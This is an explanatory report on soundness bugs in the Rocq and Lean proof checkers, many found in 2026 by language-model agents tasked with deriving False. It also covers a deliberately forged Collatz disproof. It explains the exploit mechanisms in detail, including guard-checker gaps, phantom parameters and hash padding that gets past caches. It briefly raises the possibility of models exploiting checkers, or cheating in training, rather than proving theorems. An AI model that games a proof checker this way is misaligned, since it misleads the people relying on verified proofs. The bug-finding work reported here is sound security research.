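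The programming language around a small kernel can also be a weakness. Adams wrote in 2012 that he could prove False in HOL Light in about five lines of code, without leaving a trace in its state. John Harrison's earlier verification of HOL Light did not cover the OCaml features that let a program change data outside the kernel's control. In the 2018 mailing-list thread *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, a contributor who did not use HOL Light said the popular attitude was to leave it to users not to exploit these holes.

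The main reply to the argument from simplicity is that bug counts depend on who is looking, so a short list of known bugs may mean that few people have looked. Users find some bugs by doing something unusual, so the number found this way depends on which features people use. Other bugs come to light only when someone reads the source code looking for them. A participant in an online discussion gave Metamath as an example, a system so simple that its verifiers do little more than substitute strings of symbols. He reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of its major verifiers, and blamed the small number of people who use Metamath or study its implementations. He did not name the verifiers or describe the bugs, so it is unclear how serious they were.

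Proof assistants also differ in what they include in the kernel. Rocq's kernel includes its compiled evaluators, so their bugs appear in its list of critical bugs. Lean's kernel does not include the compiler, so the string-function bug that Trail of Bits found, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, was not a kernel bug. A comparable bug in Rocq would probably have counted as critical.

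Rocq's list of critical bugs is thus long partly because its logic is complicated, but also because it has fast evaluators, a broad definition of a critical bug and a few developers who were good at finding such bugs. To separate these causes, people would have to search several kernels with equal skill and the same definition of a bug.

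## A language model's search for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean in March 2026

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to do much of the work of searching for proofs of False in Rocq, Lean's official kernel and the external checkers nanoda and Lean4Lean. The search found seven proofs in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

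### The set-up and the results

Stérin reused the set-up of an experiment he had run a month earlier with Yannick Forster, a Rocq researcher at the French institute Inria. That experiment tested whether the model could write ordinary proofs. Stérin (2026) reports in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq development on the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a Turing machine of a given size can run before it stops. Seventy percent of its proofs were shorter than the originals. The model also proved in Lean that a program in the toy language Fractran never stops.

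For the bug search, Stérin changed the goal to proving False. Since False has no valid proof, the model could succeed only by finding a bug. If a kernel accepts a proof of False that uses no axioms and switches off no safety checks, that is enough to show there is a bug, even if the model's explanation of it is wrong.

Claude was prompted to work as a team of agents, which are running copies of the model that can read files, run programs and act on the output. To test whether a kernel omits a check, an agent can write a definition that should fail that check, run the kernel on it and use any error message to revise the attempt. A team can investigate several possible bugs at once.

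The search took about 72 hours of compute. The agents started with the source code, lists of earlier bugs, and tips from experts.

| Program | Proofs of False | Other bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 | 3 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 | 4 across the Lean programs |
| nanoda | 2 | |
| Lean4Lean | 1 | |

Rocq's developers had fixed about four critical bugs a year since 2014, so this one search found nearly two years' worth. The comparison is rough because Rocq's list of critical bugs includes some outside the kernel's own code.

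### Growth that the guard checker missed

One of the bugs was in the guard checker. Its basic rule for a recursive definition, which Rocq calls a fixpoint, is that some argument must become smaller at every recursive call. Other arguments may grow. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give an addition function that works like this:

add(0, n) = n

add(m + 1, n) = add(m, n + 1)

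The second argument grows at each call, but the first shrinks, so the function stops.

Recursion inside another recursive function is harder to check. Suppose f receives m + 1 and passes m to a recursive helper, which later calls f on the number it received. That call is safe if the helper has kept m unchanged, since m is smaller than m + 1. The guard checker therefore looks for uniform parameters, which are arguments that a function passes unchanged to its own recursive calls. Anything the checker has established about such an argument at the start remains true throughout the helper's recursion.

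The faulty version of the guard checker inspected only calls from a function to itself, according to VulnCheck's security advisory *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*. If two helpers called each other and neither called itself, the checker found no call that changed a parameter, so it treated every parameter as uniform.

A simplified definition shows how this leads to a contradiction. The helpers g and h are defined together inside f:

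```
f(0)     = 0
f(m + 1) = g(m, 1)

    g(x, 0)     = 0
    g(x, k + 1) = h(x + 1, k)
    h(x, k)     = f(x) + 1
```

The faulty check goes through these steps:

1. The argument of f is m + 1, so m is smaller, and f may call itself on m.
2. f passes m to g under the name x. At this point x is smaller than the argument of f.
3. Neither g nor h calls itself, so the checker treats x as unchanged throughout.
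4. In h, the checker still treats x as smaller than the argument of f and accepts the call f(x).

The third step is wrong because g passes x + 1 to h. The second argument of g does shrink on the way, so the recursion between the helpers looks harmless. But by the time h calls f, the number has grown back to its original size. For the argument 1, Rocq computes

f(1) = g(0, 1) = h(1, 0) = f(1) + 1

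No natural number equals its own successor, so False follows, as it does from the equation f(n) = f(n) + 1 in the first section. If g had passed on x instead of x + 1, the result would have been f(m + 1) = f(m) + 1, which defines an ordinary function that returns its argument. The checker needs a rule for uniform parameters to accept useful definitions like that one.

VulnCheck dates the bug to Coq 8.20. The previous section counted 49 fixed bugs in that release's list, which does not include this one because nobody knew about it yet. The proof needs no axioms, plug-ins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions`, Rocq's command for listing what a theorem depends on, reports nothing unusual. Rechecking with coqchk would probably not have exposed the bug either, since coqchk uses the kernel's guard checker.

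### A function hidden in an argument

In the second bug, the guard checker missed the dangerous recursive call itself. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes a recursive function that passes itself as an argument to a second recursive function, which calls the first function on a value that is not smaller.

The following sketch has this form. Here f takes a number and returns a proposition, and the arrow means "implies":

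```
f(0)     = True
f(m + 1) = apply(f, m)

    apply(p, 0)     = (p(1) → False)
    apply(p, k + 1) = apply(p, k)
```

The dangerous call is p(1), because p stands for f. If the user had written f(1) directly in the second line, the guard checker would have rejected it, since 1 is not a smaller part of m + 1. It would also have rejected the call if it had been hidden in a non-recursive definition, because it unfolds such definitions. But it did not follow f into a second recursive function, so it never compared 1 with m + 1.

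Call the proposition f(1) by the shorter name T. Rocq computes

T = f(1) = apply(f, 0) = (f(1) → False) = (T → False)

T is now definitionally equal to its own negation, much like a sentence that states its own falsehood. Let t be any proof of T. Because T equals T → False, t is also a function that turns proofs of T into proofs of False. It can therefore take itself as its argument, and t(t) is a proof of False. Now define

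s(t) = t(t)

This function takes a proof of T and returns a proof of False, so its type is T → False. s is therefore also a proof of T, by the same equality. Applying s to itself gives s(s), a proof of False that depends on no assumptions.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72705* notes that the exploit uses only definitions and no tactics, the commands that Rocq users normally write to build proofs. VulnCheck lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected and does not name the version that introduced the bug, so the bug may be much older than the fault with uniform parameters.

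The same change to Rocq's code, number 21684, fixed both bugs. The public bug reports are numbered 21682 and 21683. These close numbers suggest that Rocq's developers dealt with the bugs quickly.

### Which public vulnerability records came from the search

In August 2026 several Rocq bugs received CVE numbers, which identify security flaws in a public catalogue. *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives 24 August as the publication date for the bug with uniform parameters. The credits show that the August records are not all new discoveries by one person or model.

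| Record | Fault | Finder credited | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72703 | growth through calls between helpers | Tristan Stérin | fixed in 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72705 | recursive function passed as an argument | Tristan Stérin | fixed in 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72704 | size information altered by a rewrite | Yann Leray | no fixed version listed on 21 November |
| CVE-2026-72714 | universe checks stay off after a module closes | Gaëtan Gilbert | conflicting records |

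VulnCheck also credits Jonathan Brossard of MOABI on all of these records. The other name changes from bug to bug, so Brossard probably helped document and publish the bugs. The two records that credit Stérin cover only two of the seven proofs of False in Rocq, so counting CVEs would understate what the search found. The public reports of the other two bugs have higher numbers, 22024 and 22287, which is consistent with their being reported later.

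Leray's bug resembles the old conflict with propositional extensionality described in the previous section. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes how it works. The guard checker uses a record called a recursive tree to track which parts of a value count as smaller. Rewriting a value along an equality between types can alter the tree of a type's parameter without changing the main type. If a second recursive function calls the one that did the rewriting, it inherits the altered tree, which the checker does not verify again.

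According to OSV's entry of the same title, the proof of False needs two axioms that follow from univalence, a principle that treats equivalent types as equal. This exploit therefore doesn't affect users who add no such axioms. Someone had proposed a fix by August, but on 21 November OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) listed no version containing it.

Gilbert's bug involves a setting that Rocq stores in two places. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module, and Rocq should switch it back on when the module closes. VulnCheck explains that Rocq restored the main setting but not the copy in the universe graph, the data structure that stores the relations between universe levels. A command that displays the setting then showed that checking was on, while the kernel kept accepting inconsistent levels. A user could derive False from Hurkens' paradox, a shorter relative of Girard's paradox.

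It is unclear whether Rocq 9.3.0 fixes this bug. In August OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* stated that no fix was available, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) still listed none on 21 November. But Vasilev's (2026) tracker for the bug in Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0 marked as the fix. Vasilev's Fedora tracker for CVE-2026-72705 had closed three seconds earlier with the same packages, although 9.2.0 had already fixed that bug. The two closures look like part of one package update, so they are weak evidence that anyone tested for Gilbert's bug.

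VulnCheck credits Jason Gross with finding a related flaw, CVE-2020-37268. If a user turns off universe checking for a definition and then passes the definition through a certain kind of module, `Print Assumptions` no longer shows that the check was off. The kernel has done what the user asked, but the report that a reader later relies on is incomplete. OpenCVE's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* reports that coqchk rejects the resulting file. Rocq's developers list the flaw among their unfixed bugs and rate the risk as moderate for people who do not use coqchk.

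VulnCheck rates the severity of all five flaws as 6.8 out of 10, or "medium". The score depends on things like whether an attack needs access to the victim's computer, not on whether a proof of False works for everyone or needs two extra axioms. Each bug's description is therefore a better guide for Rocq users deciding what to worry about.

### The truncated number in Lean

One of the four other Lean bugs was an integer truncation. A 32-bit number can be at most 2³² − 1. If a program puts a larger number into 32 bits, it keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², so 2³² becomes 0 and 2³² + 1 becomes 1.

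The bug would matter only for a structure with 2³² fields or so. If a kernel shortens the number of a field in this way, it confuses field 2³² with field 0. An attacker could try to exploit the confusion by building a value s that has 0 in field 0 and 1 in field 2³². Two ways of reading the same field could then disagree:

field 2³² of s = 1 (by the recursor, which receives all the fields in order)

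field 2³² of s = 0 (by a direct read with the shortened number)

Together they would give 0 = 1.

The search did not turn this into a proof of False because the structure would be impractically large. Lean represents a structure's constructor as a function with one argument per field, so the constructor's type would contain more than four billion nested function types. At 16 bytes each, which is less than Lean uses, they would fill 64 GiB of memory before the kernel had derived the recursor. Carneiro's overflow exploit needed 2²⁴ nested operations, and this one would need 256 times as many.

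The official kernel would probably stop even earlier, because Lean now crashes at the 20-bit limit behind Carneiro's overflow. The recursor has to refer to every field through a variable, so it would exceed that limit thousands of times over.

The truncation is still worth fixing. Lean's logic allows large structures, so only memory and an unrelated limit prevent the exploit. A developer who later raised that limit or found a more compact way to store structures might break soundness without realizing it.

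### Proofs of False in nanoda and Lean4Lean

The three proofs of False in external checkers matter to people who use these programs to double-check proofs, but they do not make Lean itself accept a false theorem.

Other evidence from around that time includes an example of a fault limited to nanoda. Nanoda had once accepted the file for the false recursor rule described in the second section, but an early copy of Lean Kernel Arena's results shows that every version of the official kernel it tested rejected the file. The Arena does not name the person who found the fault, so it may or may not be one of Stérin's two.

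The proof of False in Lean4Lean is more surprising because Lean4Lean is a port of the official kernel. If the proof worked only in Lean4Lean, it must have exploited something the port does differently. The proof does not necessarily contradict Carneiro's verification, because that verification is unfinished.

### How much of the result belongs to the model

Anyone can confirm the Rocq bugs, whatever their view of the method, by running an affected version of Rocq on the proofs and seeing that it accepts False. The experiment also shows that a publicly available model could help find several such bugs, in about three days of compute, in a kernel that experts had studied for decades.

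Experts supplied tips before the search and helped throughout, so the search does not show that the model could have found the proofs of False alone. Choosing where to look is one of the hardest parts of an audit, and an expert who suggests looking at how the guard checker treats nested functions has done part of that work. Stérin ran no control without the tips, so nobody can tell how many of the ten proofs the model would have found from source code and old bug lists.

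A control run would have needed the same model, prompt and compute, with only the tips removed. Several runs with the tips and several without would have been better, since agents make different choices each time and one run may succeed by luck. Testing the model on old versions of Rocq would take fewer resources but be less informative, because the model may remember published descriptions of their bugs from its training.

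The model also sometimes classified exploitable bugs as harmless. It had found the faulty code but misjudged what an attacker could do with it. Such mistakes are easy to make because showing that a bug is harmless requires ruling out every possible exploit, whereas one working proof is enough to show that it is exploitable. An expert who questions the model's assessment can catch the mistake, but in a search without experts, the bug might remain listed as a minor problem.

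Seven of the bugs did not lead to a proof of False. For the truncated number in Lean, there is a specific obstacle to such a proof, which anyone can check. For the other six, the lack of an exploit may only mean that neither the model nor the experts found one in the time available.

### Seven in Rocq and none in Lean

Luck alone is a poor explanation for the difference between Rocq and Lean's official kernel. If each of the seven bugs had been equally likely to turn up in either kernel, the chance of all seven being in Rocq would be

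(1/2)⁷ = 1/128

or a little under 1%. This treats the bugs as independent, which they may not be. One change fixed both of the bugs explained above, and finding the first may have led the agents to the second. If the seven proofs came from only four separate weaknesses, the chance would be 1 in 16.

The unequal tips are a more serious problem. Rocq received more precise ones than Lean. Suppose that both kernels had equally many bugs within reach, but the better tips made the Rocq search five times as productive. Seven finds in Rocq would then correspond to an expected 1.4 in Lean. With the usual formula for rare, independent events, the chance of finding none in Lean would be

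e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.25

or about one in four. The factor of five is only an assumption, but without a control run there is no measurement to replace it. Expertise may also have favoured Rocq in a less direct way. Forster, who worked with Stérin on the February experiment, had already begun with Yee-Jian Tan to write a faithful version of the guard checker in Rocq, as a step towards proving things about it.

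The two kernels differ in ways that could produce a real difference. Rocq's guard checker dates from the 1990s, has been extended and repaired by several people since, and has no exact specification. Lean's kernel has no guard checker, so neither of the two bugs explained above could occur there in the same form. This supports the view that accepting recursive definitions directly adds risk to a kernel, but it provides little evidence about the rest of Lean's kernel, such as the code that derives recursors.

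The result also does not show that Lean's official kernel was free of soundness bugs in March. The Lean Language Reference credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, and its notes on the next release list several more. Unless all of these bugs entered the code after March, Stérin's search missed at least one.

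## Lean kernel bugs found with language models in summer 2026

Stérin's March search found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. By mid-September, people working with language models had found five such proofs, four through bugs in the kernel and one through Lean's runtime. Lean's developers fixed the bugs in a quick series of releases.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Soundness bugs fixed | Found by |
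|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1 | 22 July | opaque constants containing unbound variables (issue 14484) | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Lean 4.32.2 | 28 July | unchecked arguments in nested inductive types (issue 14576) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
| Lean 4.33.0 | 10 August | both of the above, three more and a possible fourth | no finder credited for the new ones |
| Lean 4.33.1 | 21 August | equality cache, test for propositions, memory counter | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models |

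### A variable that no longer existed

To check a function, the kernel creates a temporary variable, called a *free variable*, for the function's argument. For the function that takes a proof h of False and returns h, the kernel records that the variable's type is False, checks the function's body and then discards the variable. A free variable has a meaning only during this check, so a finished declaration must not contain one.

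Hulin's bug concerned opaque constants. The kernel checks the value of an opaque constant once and never unfolds it afterwards, so later proofs can use only its type. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* explains that the kernel looked for stray free variables in definitions and theorems but not in opaque constants. A hostile metaprogram could exploit the omission in four steps:

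1. It makes the kernel create a temporary variable x of type False. The kernel stores x's type in a cache.
2. It restores the earlier list of variables in scope, so x no longer exists. The cache entry remains.
3. It submits an opaque constant of type False whose value is x.
4. The kernel looks in the cache before testing whether x is in scope. It finds the type False there and accepts the constant.

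The constant is now a proof of False that depends on no axioms. Lean's developers fixed the bug by adding the missing check for opaque constants. The first safe version is probably 4.32.1, which they released specifically for this bug, although VulnCheck names 4.32.2.

The attack relies on a cache entry left in a running process's memory. Comparator runs the kernel on the exported proof in a new process, where the cache starts empty, so the kernel would find no type for x. This explains the Lean Language Reference's statement that the bug did not affect comparator users.

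It is unclear how Hulin and the model divided the work. A careful reader of the source code could notice the mistake, because the kernel handles definitions, theorems and opaque constants in much the same way, and only the code for opaque constants lacked the check. VulnCheck lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as vulnerable. If that is right, the bug was already in the kernel when Stérin's agents searched it in March.

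### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, for example, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository containing a purported disproof of it. The repository contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the kernel accepted the result without extra axioms. According to de Moura's postmortem, the disproof was produced with AI assistance. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out with the fix the same day.

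Lean 4.32.2, a stable version with the fix, had been available for several days by 2 August. But on that day Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told a security mailing list that no stable version contained the fix, and advised users to install a nightly development build. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, lists 4.32.2 as safe and the first test version of 4.33.0 as vulnerable. Users who had installed that test version therefore lacked the fix, despite its higher version number.

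### Why the kernel copies a type

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if its definition places the new type inside another inductive type. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, uses trees as an example:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a list of smaller trees below it. A node with an empty list is a leaf. The type is nested because `Tree` appears inside `List`.

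To derive the recursor for trees, the kernel also has to deal with lists of trees. Breitner had assumed that the elaborator translated nested types into simpler ones before the kernel saw them. Reading the kernel's source code, he found that the kernel does this itself. It makes a temporary copy of `List` that can hold only trees, called an auxiliary type:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : ListTree → Tree

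inductive ListTree where
  | nil  : ListTree
  | cons : Tree → ListTree → ListTree
```

The kernel checks these two definitions together and derives their recursors. It then changes `ListTree` back to `List Tree` everywhere, so users never see the copy.

### How an ill-typed argument escaped

This method is safe only if the kernel checks everything it later puts back. It does for `List Tree` because the only argument of `List`, `Tree`, also appears in the copy. The problem arises with phantom parameters, which don't appear in any of the constructors' fields.

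The following schematic declaration has one. It leaves out everything that an attacker would need to derive a contradiction.

```
inductive Box (A : Type) (b : Bool) where
  | empty : Box A b
  | put   : A → Box A b

inductive E where
  | node : Box E bad → E
```

`Box` takes a type A and a Boolean b. Its only field has type A, so b is a phantom parameter. In the definition of `E`, the word `bad` stands for an ill-typed term in the place where a Boolean belongs. The faulty kernel processed such a definition as follows:

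1. It found `Box E bad` inside the definition of `E` and started an auxiliary type, which we can call `BoxE`.
2. It copied the constructors of `Box`, replacing A with `E` and b with `bad`. Since no field mentions b, `bad` did not appear in any field of the copy.
3. It replaced `Box E bad` with `BoxE` in the definition of `E`.
4. It checked `E` and `BoxE`, found nothing wrong and derived the recursors.
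5. It changed `BoxE` back to `Box E bad` and stored the result in the environment.

The environment then contained a term that the kernel had never checked. Later steps do not recheck what is in the environment, so an attacker could build a proof of False from the ill-typed term.

In the Collatz file, the ill-typed term was a projection, which reads a numbered field of a structure. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes it as a projection for a structure C applied to a value of an unrelated structure W. A kernel that allows this treats whatever W stores as if it had the type C declares. This can turn a proof of True into a proof of False, as in the earlier `Wrapper` example.

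Kumar's file also contained two expressions padded to have the same hash code. Brossard presents the wrong projection and the matching hash codes as part of the root cause. Lutra Security instead describes the matching codes as a way to get past the kernel's caches, and Lean Kernel Arena describes the projection as only the payload. The fix supports this second account because it addresses the unchecked argument and does not change the hash codes.

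With the fix, the kernel type-checks the arguments of `Box E bad` even if they do not appear in the auxiliary type. It finds a C projection applied to a W and rejects the definition. If the argument were `true` instead of `bad`, the kernel would still accept the definition.

Lean's developers later found that phantom parameters could also hide violations of the rule that a type must keep the same parameter wherever it appears in its own definition. For example, a definition of `E A` may not mention `E (List A)`. But `E (List A)` can be a well-typed term, so the July fix would not reject it as an argument for a phantom parameter. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean 4.33.1 also closed this gap. The developers classified the change as hardening, meaning extra protection against possible mistakes, and reported no proof of False that used the gap.

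### Why comparator did not stop it

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the Collatz bug, because the elaborator checks all the arguments of `Box`, including phantom ones. The attacker needed a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Hulin's bug also needed a metaprogram, but the Collatz exploit did not depend on the memory of the process that ran it, because the ill-typed argument was part of the definition itself. lean4export wrote the argument to the export file, and Comparator then passed the definition to a new copy of the kernel, which made the same mistake. An outdated version of nanoda also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug.

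Brossard used the bug to prove 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0, even with the kernel on its strictest setting. Both Lean and leanchecker, which replays declarations as lean4checker does, reported that the proof depended on no axioms. An attacker could hide a metaprogram like his in a package that other people's projects use. Brossard warned that this would undermine security certifications that rely on Lean proofs, and advised organisations to recheck those proofs with a repaired kernel. He gave no example of a certified product with a forged proof.

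Someone who read the repository had a better chance of noticing the problem. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof would fool experts for at least 48 hours. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it on the Lean forum. Max expects this to happen, but he says that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

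Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, says a simple way to expose the malformed definition is to write it out as ordinary Lean source code, because the elaborator then reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could do this automatically for every declaration in a suspect proof. This works well for the Collatz bug because the elaborator has a check that the kernel lacked. It would be less useful for a bug in a rule that both the elaborator and the kernel implement incorrectly.

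### Whether the model was looking for a bug

The available evidence suggests that the Collatz exploit was deliberate, and not the accident that Rute feared, in which a model trying to prove a theorem learns to exploit the checker instead. Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to publicise his company, whose product uses Candle, the verified implementation of HOL Light that Kumar helped write. The padding for the hash codes is also hard to explain as part of an honest attempt at the conjecture. According to de Moura's postmortem, the proof was built so that the old version of nanoda would accept the term that the official kernel never inspected.

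It is unclear how much the model contributed. Kumar may have noticed the missing check and asked the model for an exploit, or he may have asked it to look for kernel bugs in general. He told Lean's developers that he could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The episode is therefore evidence that a person using a model can turn a kernel bug into a convincing false theorem, but it is not good evidence that a model will do so unprompted.

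Max also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff deliberately found all the bugs that OpenAI reported in August, or whether some turned up when models cheated during training. Lean's developers say the three bugs were found through "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search but leaves open what first led OpenAI to look.

### The kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0

In response to the Collatz bug, De Moura said publicly that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems had become so good at exploiting kernel bugs. The Lean Language Reference announced that the Lean FRO would invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers.

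The developers must have proposed and finished ten of the twelve kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0 during the 13 days before the release, because the project numbers its changes in order and those ten have higher numbers than the Collatz fix. The following table sorts the changes by their descriptions in the Lean Language Reference.

| Kind of change | What the kernel now does | Change number |
|---|---|---|
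| Soundness bug that survives export | Checks arguments for phantom parameters | 14577 |
| | Recognises universe levels that may turn out to mean Prop | 14613 |
| Soundness bug that needs a hostile metaprogram in the same process | Rejects free variables in opaque constants | 14498 |
| | Fixes a fault in the module system | 14609 |
| | Rejects names that contain `_nested` | 14616 |
| Possible soundness bug that does not affect comparator | Checks for free variables in more places | 14607 |
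| Hardening, or no known effect on soundness | Checks that recursive definitions use their level parameters uniformly | 14608 |
| | Simplifies more levels in inductive types | 14615 |
| | Adds checks for nested inductive types | 14621 |
| | Compares structure names when comparing projections | 14631 |
| | Checks more of its own assumptions | 14632 |
| | Checks the types of local variables sooner | 14633 |

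Change 14613 concerns Prop, which has universe level 0. A level can equal 0 without being written as 0. For example, imax(1, u) is 0 when u is 0 and at least 1 otherwise, so a type at that level is a proposition for some values of u and ordinary data for others. A kernel that failed to recognise a possible proposition could let someone read data out of a proof, as with the stored Boolean described earlier. This is probably why the mistake was dangerous, though the release note describes the change only briefly.

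The kernel gives the temporary copies described above internal names containing `_nested`. Before change 14616, an attacker who gave another type such a name could make the kernel confuse that type with a copy. The kernel now rejects these names from users.

Several of the fixes are in places where someone had just found a bug. Change 14607 extends the search for free variables that Hulin's bug had shown to be incomplete. Changes 14577, 14615, 14616 and 14621 all concern inductive types, which Carneiro has not yet verified in Lean4Lean. Thomas also singles out inductive types, especially nested ones, as a weak point. As in Rocq's record, looking near a recent fix seems to have been a good way to find more bugs.

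### Three more proofs of False from OpenAI

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean's developers fixed the bugs in Lean 4.33.1, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them. The bugs, introduced in an earlier section, were in the equality cache that stored linked groups, the test for propositions that let a proof read out a Boolean, and the memory counter that could overflow. All three need deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check untrusted proofs but not those who check only their own code.

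The attack on the equality cache shows how much planning an exploit can need. It made the kernel derive a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule. For the natural numbers, the correct rule for a successor is

rec(n + 1) = step(n, rec(n))

Here `step` is the function that the user supplies for successors. Its second argument, the result for n, is the induction hypothesis in a proof by induction. Suppose that the recursor's type requires `step` to take both arguments, but the rule supplies only one:

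rec(n + 1) = step(n)

The right-hand side is now a function that still needs an argument, but the recursor's type requires a finished result. If the surrounding proof supplies another argument, it fills the position meant for the induction hypothesis.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains how the exploit produced this mismatch with a specially designed type. The kernel examined the type's constructors once to work out the recursor's type and again to work out its rules. Both times it checked whether a particular constructor argument was recursive, since only recursive arguments come with an induction hypothesis. The exploit made the result depend on whether two expressions, A and C, were equal.

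A direct comparison of A and C failed, but the kernel had found both equal to a third expression, so the cache had put them in one group. The kernel consulted the group only if the expressions it was comparing had the same hash code. Those codes depended partly on the names of temporary variables, and the kernel used different names when working out the type than when working out the rules. The exploit included padding that made the codes match only while the kernel worked out the type, so the kernel counted the argument as recursive at that stage but not when it worked out the rules.

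The resulting recursor required `step` to take four arguments but passed it only three. This shifted the arguments, so a proposition could be made to reduce to the type of Booleans. False could then be proved as in Carneiro's overflow exploit.

Exporting to a file did not remove the bad recursor, because a vulnerable kernel that read the file derived the same recursor again. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda rejected both. Nanoda did accept the false proof that used the bug in the test for propositions. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not have that bug.

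Lean's developers replaced the groups with a cache that stores only the pairs the kernel has compared. They also added a check on every recursor that the kernel generates, which requires each rule's result to have the type that the recursor is supposed to return. Checking only that the result has some type would not be enough, because `step(n)` in the example above also has a type, namely a function type. The new check would catch this kind of mismatch even if a different bug caused it.

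The developers had to repair the test for propositions twice. They first corrected the main function, but the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the old version. A comment beside that copy already stated that the code should use the main function. Selsam also submitted an exploit generated by OpenAI's models, and the developers added it to Lean's tests.

### The “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem

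In September 2026, Trail of Bits published the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described in the first section, which its staff found with help from GPT-5.6. The false proof was far shorter than the complete formal proof Anthropic had recently announced, which took 13 million lines of Lean.

This bug worked only if Lean trusted compiled code, unlike the kernel bugs found that summer, so Trail of Bits did not class it as a kernel soundness bug. The list of axioms gave a warning here, but not for Hulin's bug or the Collatz disproof.

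The string function gave the wrong answer that the proof exploited. It also had a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and Lean's team merged the fix about three hours after the report. The wrong answer took five days to fix. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0.

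Selsam's counter overflow also led to a use-after-free, but that one could corrupt the official kernel while it was checking a proof. The Trail of Bits proof did not use its memory error.

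## How much agreement between checkers and an unsuccessful search can show

In March 2026, the month of Stérin's search, Leonardo de Moura argued that an attacker who wants a false theorem accepted must defeat all the independent kernels at once. Requiring several kernels to accept a proof does protect a user from a bug in any one of them, but the argument leaves open how hard it is to defeat several at once. Four months later, Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

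### One file, two unrelated bugs

The official kernel failed to check certain arguments in nested inductive types. Nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, which was a projection (a term that reads a field of a structure), but it had a separate bug. A checker must confirm that the value being read belongs to the structure that the projection names. According to de Moura's postmortem, the version of nanoda that accepted the file was a week old and did not verify the name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and the fix was already out when Gopinathan reported Lean's bug.

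An attacker who knows one bug in each kernel still has to combine them in a single proof whose every step passes both programs. Two separate exploits in the same file would fail, because nanoda would reject the one meant for the official kernel, and the official kernel would reject the one meant for nanoda. The Collatz bug made combining unusually easy, because the official kernel ignored the term in the unchecked position, so the attacker could put the one kind of mistake that nanoda missed there. According to the Lean Language Reference, the nature of the bug allowed such combinations.

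Adding Lean4Lean as a third checker would not have given reliable protection. Its code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it had the same bug, and an attacker would have needed only two bugs to fool all three checkers.

De Moura's postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both programs up to date. An up-to-date nanoda would indeed have rejected the Collatz file. The other exploits from that summer give a more mixed picture:

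| Fault exploited in the official kernel or its runtime | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (Collatz) | Old version accepted the file, through a different bug | Had the same bug |
| Equality cache | Rejected both exploits | Uses a similar cache; no published verdict |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the exploit | Probably unaffected |
| Memory counter | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

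Nanoda accepted two of these four. With the test for propositions, the port was probably a safer second checker than the independent program. Four exploits are too few to give a rate, and they aren't a random sample. But for judging how often a second kernel stops a deliberately built exploit, they are better evidence than any calculation.

### Why the two bugs surfaced together

Kumar believes it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug and Lean's bug became known within days of each other, though he cannot rule out that the model he used had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner proposed a third explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

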